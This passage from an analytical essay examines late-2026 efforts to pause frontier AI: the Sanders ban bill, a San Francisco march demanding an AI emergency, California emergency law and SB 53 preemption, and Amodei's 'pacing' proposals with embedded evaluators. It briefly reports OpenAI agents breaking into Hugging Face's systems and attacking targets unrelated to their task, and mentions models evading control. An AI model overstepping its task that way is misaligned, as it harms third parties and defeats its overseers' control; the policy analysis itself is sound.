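Senator Bernie Sanders also began by appealing to the companies. In an August 2026 letter, his Senate office accused them of betraying their own commitments. The letter quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge and two promises from 2025, Meta's to "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk and OpenAI's to "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. The companies had promised to stop at a certain level of danger regardless of what anyone else did, so their commitments were stricter than the marchers' demand. Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge by August.

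On September 3, two weeks before the march, Sanders called for a law banning superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, six days after the march. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

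The bill fills several of the gaps in the marchers' demand. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office, the pause would last until the regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would therefore have conditions for ending and someone to judge when they were met, although a slow or hostile administration could prolong it for years. Companies would not have to trust one another's promises, because the penalties would make it much less attractive for any one of them to continue development while the others paused.

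But those penalties would not stop a Chinese company training models in China. The conditional pause would cover the whole world, but only if every major developer agreed. Sanders would stop American companies first, the outcome their leaders have said they fear most.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the bill. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, said that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

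The companies had also looked to governments. In February Anthropic wrote that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, perhaps through national regulation. In July the signers of the pacing letter addressed the US government, and Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The payoff example suggests why executives, campaigners and a senator all turned to governments. If racing while the others pause is tempting enough, promises between companies can't sustain a pause, and someone must have the power to punish any company that breaks it.

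Congress was unlikely to impose a binding pause soon. Cappelletti thought the Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The marchers had already appealed to a more local government before the bill appeared.

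## The demand that San Francisco declare an AI emergency

The marchers wanted Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare an emergency, which is a formal act with a fixed procedure. Whether the city could enforce a pause on frontier development would depend on what the declaration allowed it to order. The call to march cited no law, included no draft order and, like the July demand, did not specify when the pause would end.

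The organizers turned to the city because Washington had not acted, but this skipped the state government. California has far more power over AI companies than any of its cities, and it had passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its law on frontier models, only a year earlier. San Francisco's advantage is that OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. But Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and Meta in Menlo Park, so an order from the city would have fallen mainly on two companies and left their rivals free to continue.

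The group also asked employees of the AI companies to join. Before the July march, Mehta had assured them that they would be supporting a shared goal, not protesting against their employers, which had already "gestured at this in principle". Mehta also thought that enough people were trying to change the companies from the inside. This appeal was harder to make in September, because employees would have been asking the city to halt their company's main work at once while rivals elsewhere carried on. In July they would have been asking only for a conditional pledge.

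Stop AI, the separate group that wants a permanent ban, had already begun protesting at City Hall. In summer 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its lead organizers, spoke there to about 20 supporters after a judge sentenced her to two weeks in jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance. She said the group was turning from executives to legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She especially hoped to persuade Board president Mandelman, whom she knew from her years at City College of San Francisco. Stop AI then called on people to speak during public comment at the Board's meeting on September 15, two days before the march.

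### The city's response

News coverage through early December 2026 records no reply from Lurie, the supervisors or the city attorney, and no resolution or hearing on an AI emergency. The press releases listed in the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *News from the Office of the Mayor* for September 10 to 25 dealt with matters such as building permits, new shops and transit funding. One, issued a week before the march, announced measures against the city's "Rent Emergency", so Lurie's office was willing to use the word for a problem it wanted to address.

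Officials may barely have noticed the demand. Barmann's advance notice of the march didn't mention City Hall or an emergency, and Torrez summarized the rally as people expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence". Lurie also had economic reasons to avoid the subject. In *Mayor Lurie Announces HumanX AI Conference Coming To San Francisco*, his office presented the city as a global hub for the industry and welcomed OpenAI's expansion in Mission Bay.

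The supervisors did order a halt to new data centers that autumn. A week before the march, Mission Local's *an S.F. supervisor quietly plans a moratorium* (2026) reported that Shamann Walton, who represents the southeast of the city, planned to introduce a temporary ban on September 15, the day Stop AI wanted its supporters at the Board. "Until we know what that is, it needs to stop," Walton said of the effect on residents. His district includes Bayview-Hunters Point, a largely low-income and historically Black neighborhood that had lived for decades with pollution from trucks, a power plant and a naval shipyard.

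The Board unanimously approved the ban on October 6, and it took effect immediately. The 45-day ban also covered the expansion of existing sites (Maxwell, 2026, *San Francisco and Oakland Pass 45-Day Moratoriums on New Data Centers*). On November 17 the supervisors unanimously extended it by ten months and 15 days because they wanted more time to study electricity, water, pollution and effects on nearby neighborhoods. The city's planners had warned that one 50-megawatt data center could use as much power as 25,000 new homes (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact Report*).

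Walton had made his plan public before the march, and the supervisors stopped construction but left AI training alone, so the vote was not an answer to the marchers. It does show that the Board would restrict a powerful industry quickly when the harm was local and the city had a suitable legal tool. Cities have long controlled what people may build on their land, but they have no comparable history of controlling what software a company may develop.

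### How a local emergency works

Under California law, declaring a local emergency gives a city or county temporary extra powers. The California Emergency Services Act defines a local emergency as the existence of disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property within the city or county. The causes it lists include fires, floods, epidemics, riots and cyberterrorism. *SB532* (2018) addressed cyberterrorism, and *SB468* later added electromagnetic pulse attacks.

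The list ends with "other conditions", so an unlisted danger can qualify. But the definition also says the conditions must be, or be likely to become, more than the city's own services can control, and must require the combined forces of other local governments.

An emergency declaration in San Francisco starts with the mayor. State law lets either a city's governing body or an official designated by ordinance declare an emergency, and San Francisco gave this power to the mayor, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Memo Legal Authority of Mayor Health Officer and BOS in Emergency*. The mayor can act before a disaster happens, because the city's administrative code allows the mayor to proclaim the "threatened existence" of an emergency.

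Under the charter of the City and County of San Francisco, the mayor must then seek the Board of Supervisors' concurrence in both the declaration and the action taken to meet the emergency. Under state law, a mayor's proclamation lapses after seven days unless the Board ratifies it. The marchers were therefore right to address both the mayor and the supervisors, since Lurie could have declared an AI emergency alone but would have needed the Board to keep it in force.

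The emergency has no fixed maximum length, but the Board must review the need for it at least every 60 days and end it as soon as conditions allow. A two-year pause would require about 12 such reviews, and a change of majority on the Board could end it at any of them.

The supervisors can also pass an emergency ordinance, which requires the votes of eight of the 11 supervisors and expires on the 61st day unless they pass it again. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Board of Supervisors Emergency Powers* (2020) found that similar cities also have this power.

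At the time of the march, the city could issue orders needed to protect life and property during a local emergency, including curfews. The charter more broadly allowed the mayor, with the Board's agreement, to direct city departments, command the help of other people and do whatever else the mayor thought necessary. A measure written for the November 2026 ballot, the City and County of San Francisco's *Legal Text Changes to Executive Branch Management*, proposed changes to the same section of the charter, including one to let the mayor reorganize departments.

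Disobeying a lawful order under the Emergency Services Act is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, but the threat of jail could matter to its managers. The city could also ask a judge for an injunction, a court order with heavier penalties for disobedience, but the judge would first have to decide whether the emergency order was lawful.

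### Whether AI fits the definition

Opponents could start by disputing that an emergency exists, an argument San Francisco has faced before. In 1975, during a strike by police and firefighters, Mayor Joseph Alioto declared an emergency and approved a 13.05% raise on his own authority. The plaintiff in *Verreos v. City and County of San Francisco* argued that no public emergency had existed and that only the supervisors could set the salaries.

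Timing would be the main difficulty in an AI case. The closest thing to a local expert assessment was Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, or less than 0.2% in each 60-day review period. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of a magnitude 6.7 or greater earthquake in the Bay Area at 72% over 30 years, or about 4% a year. San Francisco manages that risk through building codes and planning rather than a permanent state of emergency.

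The marchers can reasonably reply that a major earthquake would kill a small fraction of the city's people, while Hubinger was talking about everyone. People can also choose to stop training a model, but they can't stop an earthquake. And if AI did escape human control, declaring an emergency afterward would probably be useless. These points support acting early, but they don't show that the extreme peril already exists.

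The act lists the Governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction as one possible cause of an emergency, so state lawmakers were evidently willing to let a forecast justify one. But the forecast must come with a warning from the Governor, and no governor had issued one about AI. In Fresno, when residents wanted an immediate ban on data centers, a representative of the city attorney's office told them that an emergency ordinance requires an imminent threat, according to The Business Journal.

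Cyberterrorism gives the marchers only limited support for an emergency declaration. The best candidate was the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which was serious, but no terrorist had sent the agents. A court would also ask what danger remained in San Francisco after the companies had contained the incident. If an AI system were attacking the city's hospitals or power supply, the mayor would have a much stronger case for orders to stop that attack. Halting all frontier training would still require a further argument.

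The requirement that the danger lie within the city is easier to meet, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill San Franciscans wherever it began. AI would also plainly be beyond the control of the city's own services. But the definition assumes that neighboring governments could help by sending people and equipment, as they do in a fire. That kind of help would not control an AI model, so the marchers would need a court to read "combined forces" as including political cooperation. The city's charter avoids some of these problems because it covers any emergency threatening the lives, property or welfare of the city or its citizens, but powers under the charter are still subject to state law.

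### What San Francisco has treated as an emergency

The best precedent for acting early is the COVID-19 declaration, which Mayor London Breed made on February 25, 2020, before the city had confirmed a case among its residents. Officials acted because they could see the disease spreading elsewhere and had good reason to expect it to reach San Francisco.

The city's most drastic order, however, relied on a state health law that gives local health officers powers against contagious disease, rather than on Breed's declaration. On March 16 the city's health officer told residents to stay at home and most businesses to close. California has no equivalent local officer for AI. Breed did use her own emergency powers to stop many evictions, which shows that a mayor's order can bind private businesses. Days later, Governor Gavin Newsom suspended state laws that might have prevented local limits on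 evictions. An AI order would probably need similar help from the state.

In December 2021 Breed declared an emergency in the Tenderloin, a poor neighborhood with many overdose deaths. The supervisors approved it 8–2, and it lapsed after 90 days. Overdoses were not a sudden disaster like a flood, so the marchers could cite this as evidence that the city interprets "emergency" broadly. But Breed mainly wanted to bypass the city's own contracting and permit rules to quickly open a center connecting drug users with services, not to close any businesses.

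For his "Fentanyl State of Emergency" in 2025, Lurie used an ordinance instead of proclaiming a local emergency under the state act. The Board passed it 10–1 that February. It sped up contracting, hiring and leasing for work on homelessness, addiction and mental health, and made it easier for officials to raise private money. Despite its name, it gave the city no power to order drug users or companies to do anything. The supervisors could pass a similar "AI emergency" ordinance to hire experts or prepare the city for cyberattacks, but it wouldn't produce the pause the marchers wanted.

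### The obstacle in SB 53

The largest legal obstacle comes from California's AI safety law, SB 53. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law requires large AI companies to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report serious risks, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate the law. None of these provisions prevents a city from ordering a pause.

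A less prominent clause in SB 53 probably does. It preempts, or overrides, local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

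The marchers' demand fits this clause closely. They wanted the city to regulate frontier companies because people could lose control of AI. The clause covers local rules and regulations as well as laws, and the Emergency Services Act uses the phrase "orders and regulations". Both points would weaken an argument by the city that a temporary emergency order isn't a local "law". A local emergency also doesn't allow a mayor to ignore state statutes. Only the Governor can suspend them during an emergency, and only some of them.

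The city could try to justify a pause on other grounds, such as job losses or electricity use. That would take the pause outside the wording of SB 53 but weaken the case for it. A rule about electricity would have to cover other heavy users and would do little about training in another state. The data-center ban avoids the clause because it applies to buildings regardless of what anyone computes in them, which is also why it can't stop a frontier model.

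SB 53 leaves the marchers one legal option, which is to demand that the mayor ask the Governor to proclaim a state of emergency. The city's administrative code allows such a request when local resources aren't enough. SB 53's clause on local rules would not apply to the Governor, who could arguably suspend it so that San Francisco could act. It is far from clear that courts would accept an AI emergency at the state level, where the definition also requires disaster or extreme peril, but this would still be a more realistic legal demand than an order from the mayor.

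### Federal law and the Constitution

Federal preemption was a risk but not a settled obstacle. In December 2025, after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't by itself override a state or local law, so the government would still have needed to persuade a judge. But a city's attempt to shut down frontier training would have been an attractive target for a legal challenge, given the White House's opposition to strict AI rules.

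The companies could also bring constitutional claims, arguing that writing and training models is protected speech. Federal courts have treated computer code as expression in some cases, but whether a training run counts is unsettled. The companies might also demand compensation for lost business. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), however, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. The city could defend a short pause more easily than an open-ended one.

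An interstate commerce challenge would be stronger if the city tried to control work elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs lived in other states, but that law controlled sales within California. A San Francisco order against a training run in Indiana would try to control the activity itself. The California constitution separately limits a city to enforcing its rules within its own boundaries. A court might never reach the harder constitutional questions, because SB 53 could settle the case first.

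### What an order could stop

Suppose an AI company based in San Francisco is halfway through a six-month training run on computers it rents in Indiana. The mayor declares an emergency, the supervisors agree, and the city forbids anyone in San Francisco to work on training a more powerful frontier model. The order stays in effect for a while before a judge rules on it.

| Activity | Could the city stop it? |
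|---|---|
| Training in a data center in San Francisco | Yes, but frontier runs need far more power than the city's sites have |
| Staff managing the run from the San Francisco office | Yes, by inspecting or closing the office |
| Staff managing it from homes in the city | On paper, but the city would struggle to find out |
| Staff managing it from Oakland or London | No |
| The computers carrying out the run in Indiana | No |

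On the first morning, the company would tell its San Francisco staff to stop work on the run, and engineers elsewhere would take over. The computers would keep running, since they don't depend on anyone being in a particular building. The city could lock the office, but that might achieve little. When the pandemic led technology companies to send their employees home in March 2020, they went on developing software.

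The order would still disrupt the company's work. Some of its best researchers might live in San Francisco and refuse to break the law, and meetings and decisions would take longer. If this caused a two-week delay, the six-month run would take about 8% longer. That delay could be expensive, but it would not amount to a pause. If the order looked likely to last, the company could move the team across the bay.

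Banning all AI computation within city limits would give San Francisco no more leverage, because it would hardly affect the hardware behind a frontier model. The largest planned expansion that the moratorium stopped was at the NOVVA site in Bayview, from nine megawatts to 36. OpenAI's partners designed its site in Abilene, Texas, for about 1,200 megawatts, more than 30 times the planned capacity of the NOVVA site. Anthropic has trained models on computers that Amazon runs in Indiana.

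The order would work only if the company's leaders voluntarily stopped the run in Indiana. The order would give them a public reason to do so. But an executive willing to stop alone wouldn't need it, and it wouldn't reassure one who feared losing to Google or a Chinese company.

### Asking for an order that would fail in court

A demand can be sensible even if it is unenforceable. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for government intervention, and the marchers proposed to test whether they would accept it in their own city. If the city issued an order and the companies sued, their lawyers would be fighting a local slowdown weeks after their leaders had called for a general one. The companies could fairly reply that they had never asked for a rule that did not also bind their competitors. But they would have to say this publicly, and explain what kind of government action they would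 accept.

The supervisors could also press the companies without ordering them to do anything. They could hold a hearing and invite Amodei and Altman to testify about the danger, or pass a resolution asking the Governor and Congress for a pause. San Francisco has made symbolic declarations before. In 2019 the Board declared a climate emergency in a resolution sponsored by Mandelman, the supervisor whom Kaufmyn hoped to win over. The resolution put the city's elected officials on record and gave campaigners a text to cite, though it did not close any oil companies. A similar resolution on AI would have needed only a majority, and it would not have conflicted with SB 53 because it would not have regulated anyone.

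By asking for enforcement as well as a declaration, the marchers made it easy for cautious officials to dismiss them. A city attorney could cite SB 53 to reject the demand without anyone having to say whether AI was dangerous. The July demand avoided this problem because it asked chief executives for a promise, which no law prevents them from making. On the other hand, officials receive many requests for resolutions, and "AI emergency" was short enough to fit on a banner. The organizers may have seen the demand mainly as a way to make the companies' own warnings sound as urgent as the companies claimed they were.

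## The companies' answer: slower development, not a stop

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have replied publicly to the marchers, but their leaders had just explained what kind of slowdown they wanted. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the rate at which AI models improve, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

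### The plan in Amodei's essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had become better at helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had acted as a devoted group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared what a similar but more capable swarm could do. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had milder incidents.

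Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. They might come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story from the day before the march, reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but METR, unlike a bank regulator, can only report what it finds and cannot punish a company. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

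The marchers had no reason to object to the assessors, since they had once asked for auditors themselves. An assessor who can see what a company is training could report a breach of a pause as easily as a breach of a limit on the speed of development.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block models that proved unsafe.

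The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan listed the four levels of agreement that Amodei described, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
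3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
4. A "full pacing, or even 'pause'", under which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

The marchers probably took the phrase "full pacing" from the fourth level, since Amodei himself had used it there alongside "pause". But he meant a treaty between governments, which he called the most difficult agreement to reach. The marchers wanted San Francisco to start with this fourth level.

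### What the other leaders endorsed

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and leading figures at three rival companies had endorsed it by 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though some endorsed more of it than others.

Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", but the post did not commit his company, SpaceXAI, to anything. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was also a major customer of Musk's data centers. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". He chaired Google DeepMind but no longer ran it, so his approval did not commit the company.

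Sam Altman went further. He agreed on the need to pace frontier development, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman had also told employees the company was considering slowing down. But he wrote publicly that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", because precautions such as monitoring and safety cases (documented, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take time and money. He wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

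Altman's definition makes pacing hard to check from outside. A company that promises to stop training more powerful models breaks its word if it trains one. But if it promises to go more slowly than it could, outsiders have little idea how fast it could have gone.

### Pacing compared with a pause

Pacing differs from both of the marchers' demands, the conditional pause and the order from the city.

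| | Pacing | Conditional pause | City order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What slows | The rate at which models improve | Training of more powerful models stops | The same, inside San Francisco |
| By how much | No figure in September; in November, a wait of 60 to 90 days after each major advance | Completely | Completely, but only in the city |
| Who decides | Companies at first, then governments | Each chief executive | The mayor and the supervisors |
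| What triggers it | Nothing more for the first step; an agreement or a law for the rest | Every other major developer credibly stops | An emergency declaration |
| If a rival refuses | A company can still take small steps alone | Nobody has to pause | The order still binds companies in the city |

The 60 to 90 days come from a law Amodei outlined in his second essay. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait that long before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would not by itself stop the company from selling the new model, or from working on the next one with older tools.

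Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of the wait in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In his group's model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He described both figures as highly uncertain. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

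In September Amodei had written that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than half a year. To gain a full year, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the law would have to slow development in other ways as well.

Amodei proposed a form of pacing that could come close to a pause. He wanted the government to be able to block the training or release of any frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. Most models might pass, but if a strict regulator refused one after another, frontier development would stop even if no one had announced a pause.

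Pacing has a clear advantage when a rival refuses to join, because a company can admit evaluators or delay one training run on its own without slowing down much.

### Why the companies prefer pacing

Amodei's most personal argument is that delaying AI could delay medical cures. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a pause of several years could lead to many preventable deaths. Medical research with existing models would continue during a pause, but discoveries that require a stronger model would have to wait, and nobody knows how much difference those would make.

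He also argued that extra time is more useful than it was in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he wrote that slowing down to study their risks would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument for slowing down now, but it doesn't favor pacing over a pause, since researchers could study the same models during either. Amodei's case for further training depends on his other claim, that powerful AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

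Governments may also find a limit on the speed of AI development easier to accept than a stop. Amodei wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. However, he also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China.

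Anthropic has a further reason to stay at the frontier, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". A leading company adopts a safety practice that attracts good candidates, and rivals copy it to avoid losing them. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made the difference. He says this works better for the company in the lead, but concedes that it also works to some extent from behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, picks up on that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so spreading them does not justify speeding up AI. His criticism makes it harder to use the recruiting effect as a reason for leading, though it does not show that the effect is weak.

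Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long safety will take. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making them that small will require many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Pacing might be enough if Amodei's estimate is right and the limits are much tighter than the ones he has proposed, but if Lifland is right, even a generous version of pacing would not provide enough time.

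### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the second step. According to Huamani and Chan, he wrote that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on the standards and limits. He didn't think a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise among rivals not to release better products could easily look like a cartel. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. The companies' worry about antitrust therefore has some basis, though it probably applies more strongly to the marchers' conditional pause than to shared safety standards, because a joint halt restricts competition much more.

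*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington showed leadership. Altman had himself weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI needed neither an exemption nor a new law before acting on safety. A company can delay its own model without an exemption, but a legal problem arises when it wants its rivals to promise the same delay.

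Gomez's company competes with the ones that would write the rules, so he had an interest in the answer. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya similarly complained that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic and stop open-source AI. But people without a competing product shared the concern. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published on the day of the march, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make the dangers worse. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed Amodei wanted to help set, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

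Amodei's second essay partly answers them. He wanted government agencies, or organizations they license, to test frontier models. He also opposed using a federal law to prevent states from going further in most areas, and thought companies that complied should still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Elected officials would have much more say under the law he wanted than under an agreement between companies. Until Congress passes one, though, the companies set their own limits, which is what Gomez and Karpf objected to. The marchers' appeal to a mayor and a board of supervisors had legal faults, but it at least left the decision to people voters can remove.

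### Evaluators inside the companies

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution doubted that the evaluators would be independent. She told the Associated Press that outside audits would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure until the companies settled their commitments and made them public. She also wanted companies to invest in scientifically valid tests, because an inspector with poor tests can't establish much, even with full access.

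Within two months both companies had published terms for outside evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

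METR's work on Anthropic that November gives some idea of how useful such terms are. METR publicly said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which an auditor controlled by the company would probably not have announced. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be sincere, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it.

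Tabassi was therefore too pessimistic about control but right that the arrangement was voluntary, since no law required either company to let the evaluators in or keep them. Amodei wanted Congress to make access compulsory for all frontier companies, and he noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry.

### The missing commitment

The organizers had complained that Anthropic's June essay committed it to nothing, and Amodei's September essay contained no firmer promise to pause. Anthropic committed to being monitored, but it did not say how much it would slow down or promise to stop if every rival did. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposed a slowdown, challenged the companies to start pacing their development without waiting for the government.

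Both companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, along with a cheaper model called Sol. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, and by November 17 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and Astra second. Amodei and Altman had both said that progress would continue, so these releases broke no promise. The companies may have held the models back for extra checks, as OpenAI had done with the first Astra in August. But any slowdown would have been hard to detect from their products alone.

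Anthropic's first measurable slowdown came with the second essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step". It is less than a quarter of the shorter period he wanted Congress to impose.

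Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI was rapidly taking over AI research, would delay the automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay would do much less, because research continues in the meantime and the training run starts later but with better methods. In his group's model, it delayed the arrival of dangerous abilities by two or three days, a figure he thought slightly too low.

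The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that slowing to 85 would have been a better comparison. He supposed, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Lifland viewed the same promise more favorably and thought it was useful practice for longer waits.

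The two companies also differed on going public. Altman said in an interview released on September 12 that OpenAI would not do so in 2026, because it had too much safety work left and could do it better as a private company. He gave the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the decision was not a response to it. Staying private relieved OpenAI of some investor pressure for a time but did not limit what it could train. Anthropic went ahead with its offering at $83 a share. On the morning it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, its shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, Parekh noted. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect these measures to cost the company much.

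### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, shortly before the shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to be the first to build it. The organizers also cited the pause commitment that Anthropic had dropped in February. According to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for a pause.

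The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, but they are unlikely to have agreed on what it should do instead, since some would want it to stop and others would presumably want it to drop the warnings. The statement is therefore better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for a pause.

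Anthropic does not appear to have issued a point-by-point reply. Amodei's second essay, 12 days later, was partly a defense of Anthropic's record. He wrote that the company had surely made many mistakes, but had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He denied that the race to the top meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though Anthropic itself would decide when that condition was met.

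A week after the second essay, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is partly consistent with his earlier position. He had called a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a freeze that bound China would remove that danger. His new condition is very close to the one in the marchers' July demand, but he was describing an agreement he would support, while the marchers had asked him to promise that Anthropic would stop when its rivals did.

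## The case against a pause

Berkowitz reported that on the Saturday Amodei published his first essay on pacing, several influential people in Silicon Valley argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. This objection is stronger against the city order than against the conditional pause, which depends on Chinese developers stopping too. Setting China aside, someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can still object that a pause would protect the leading companies, lead to deaths or never happen.

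### Protection for the leading companies

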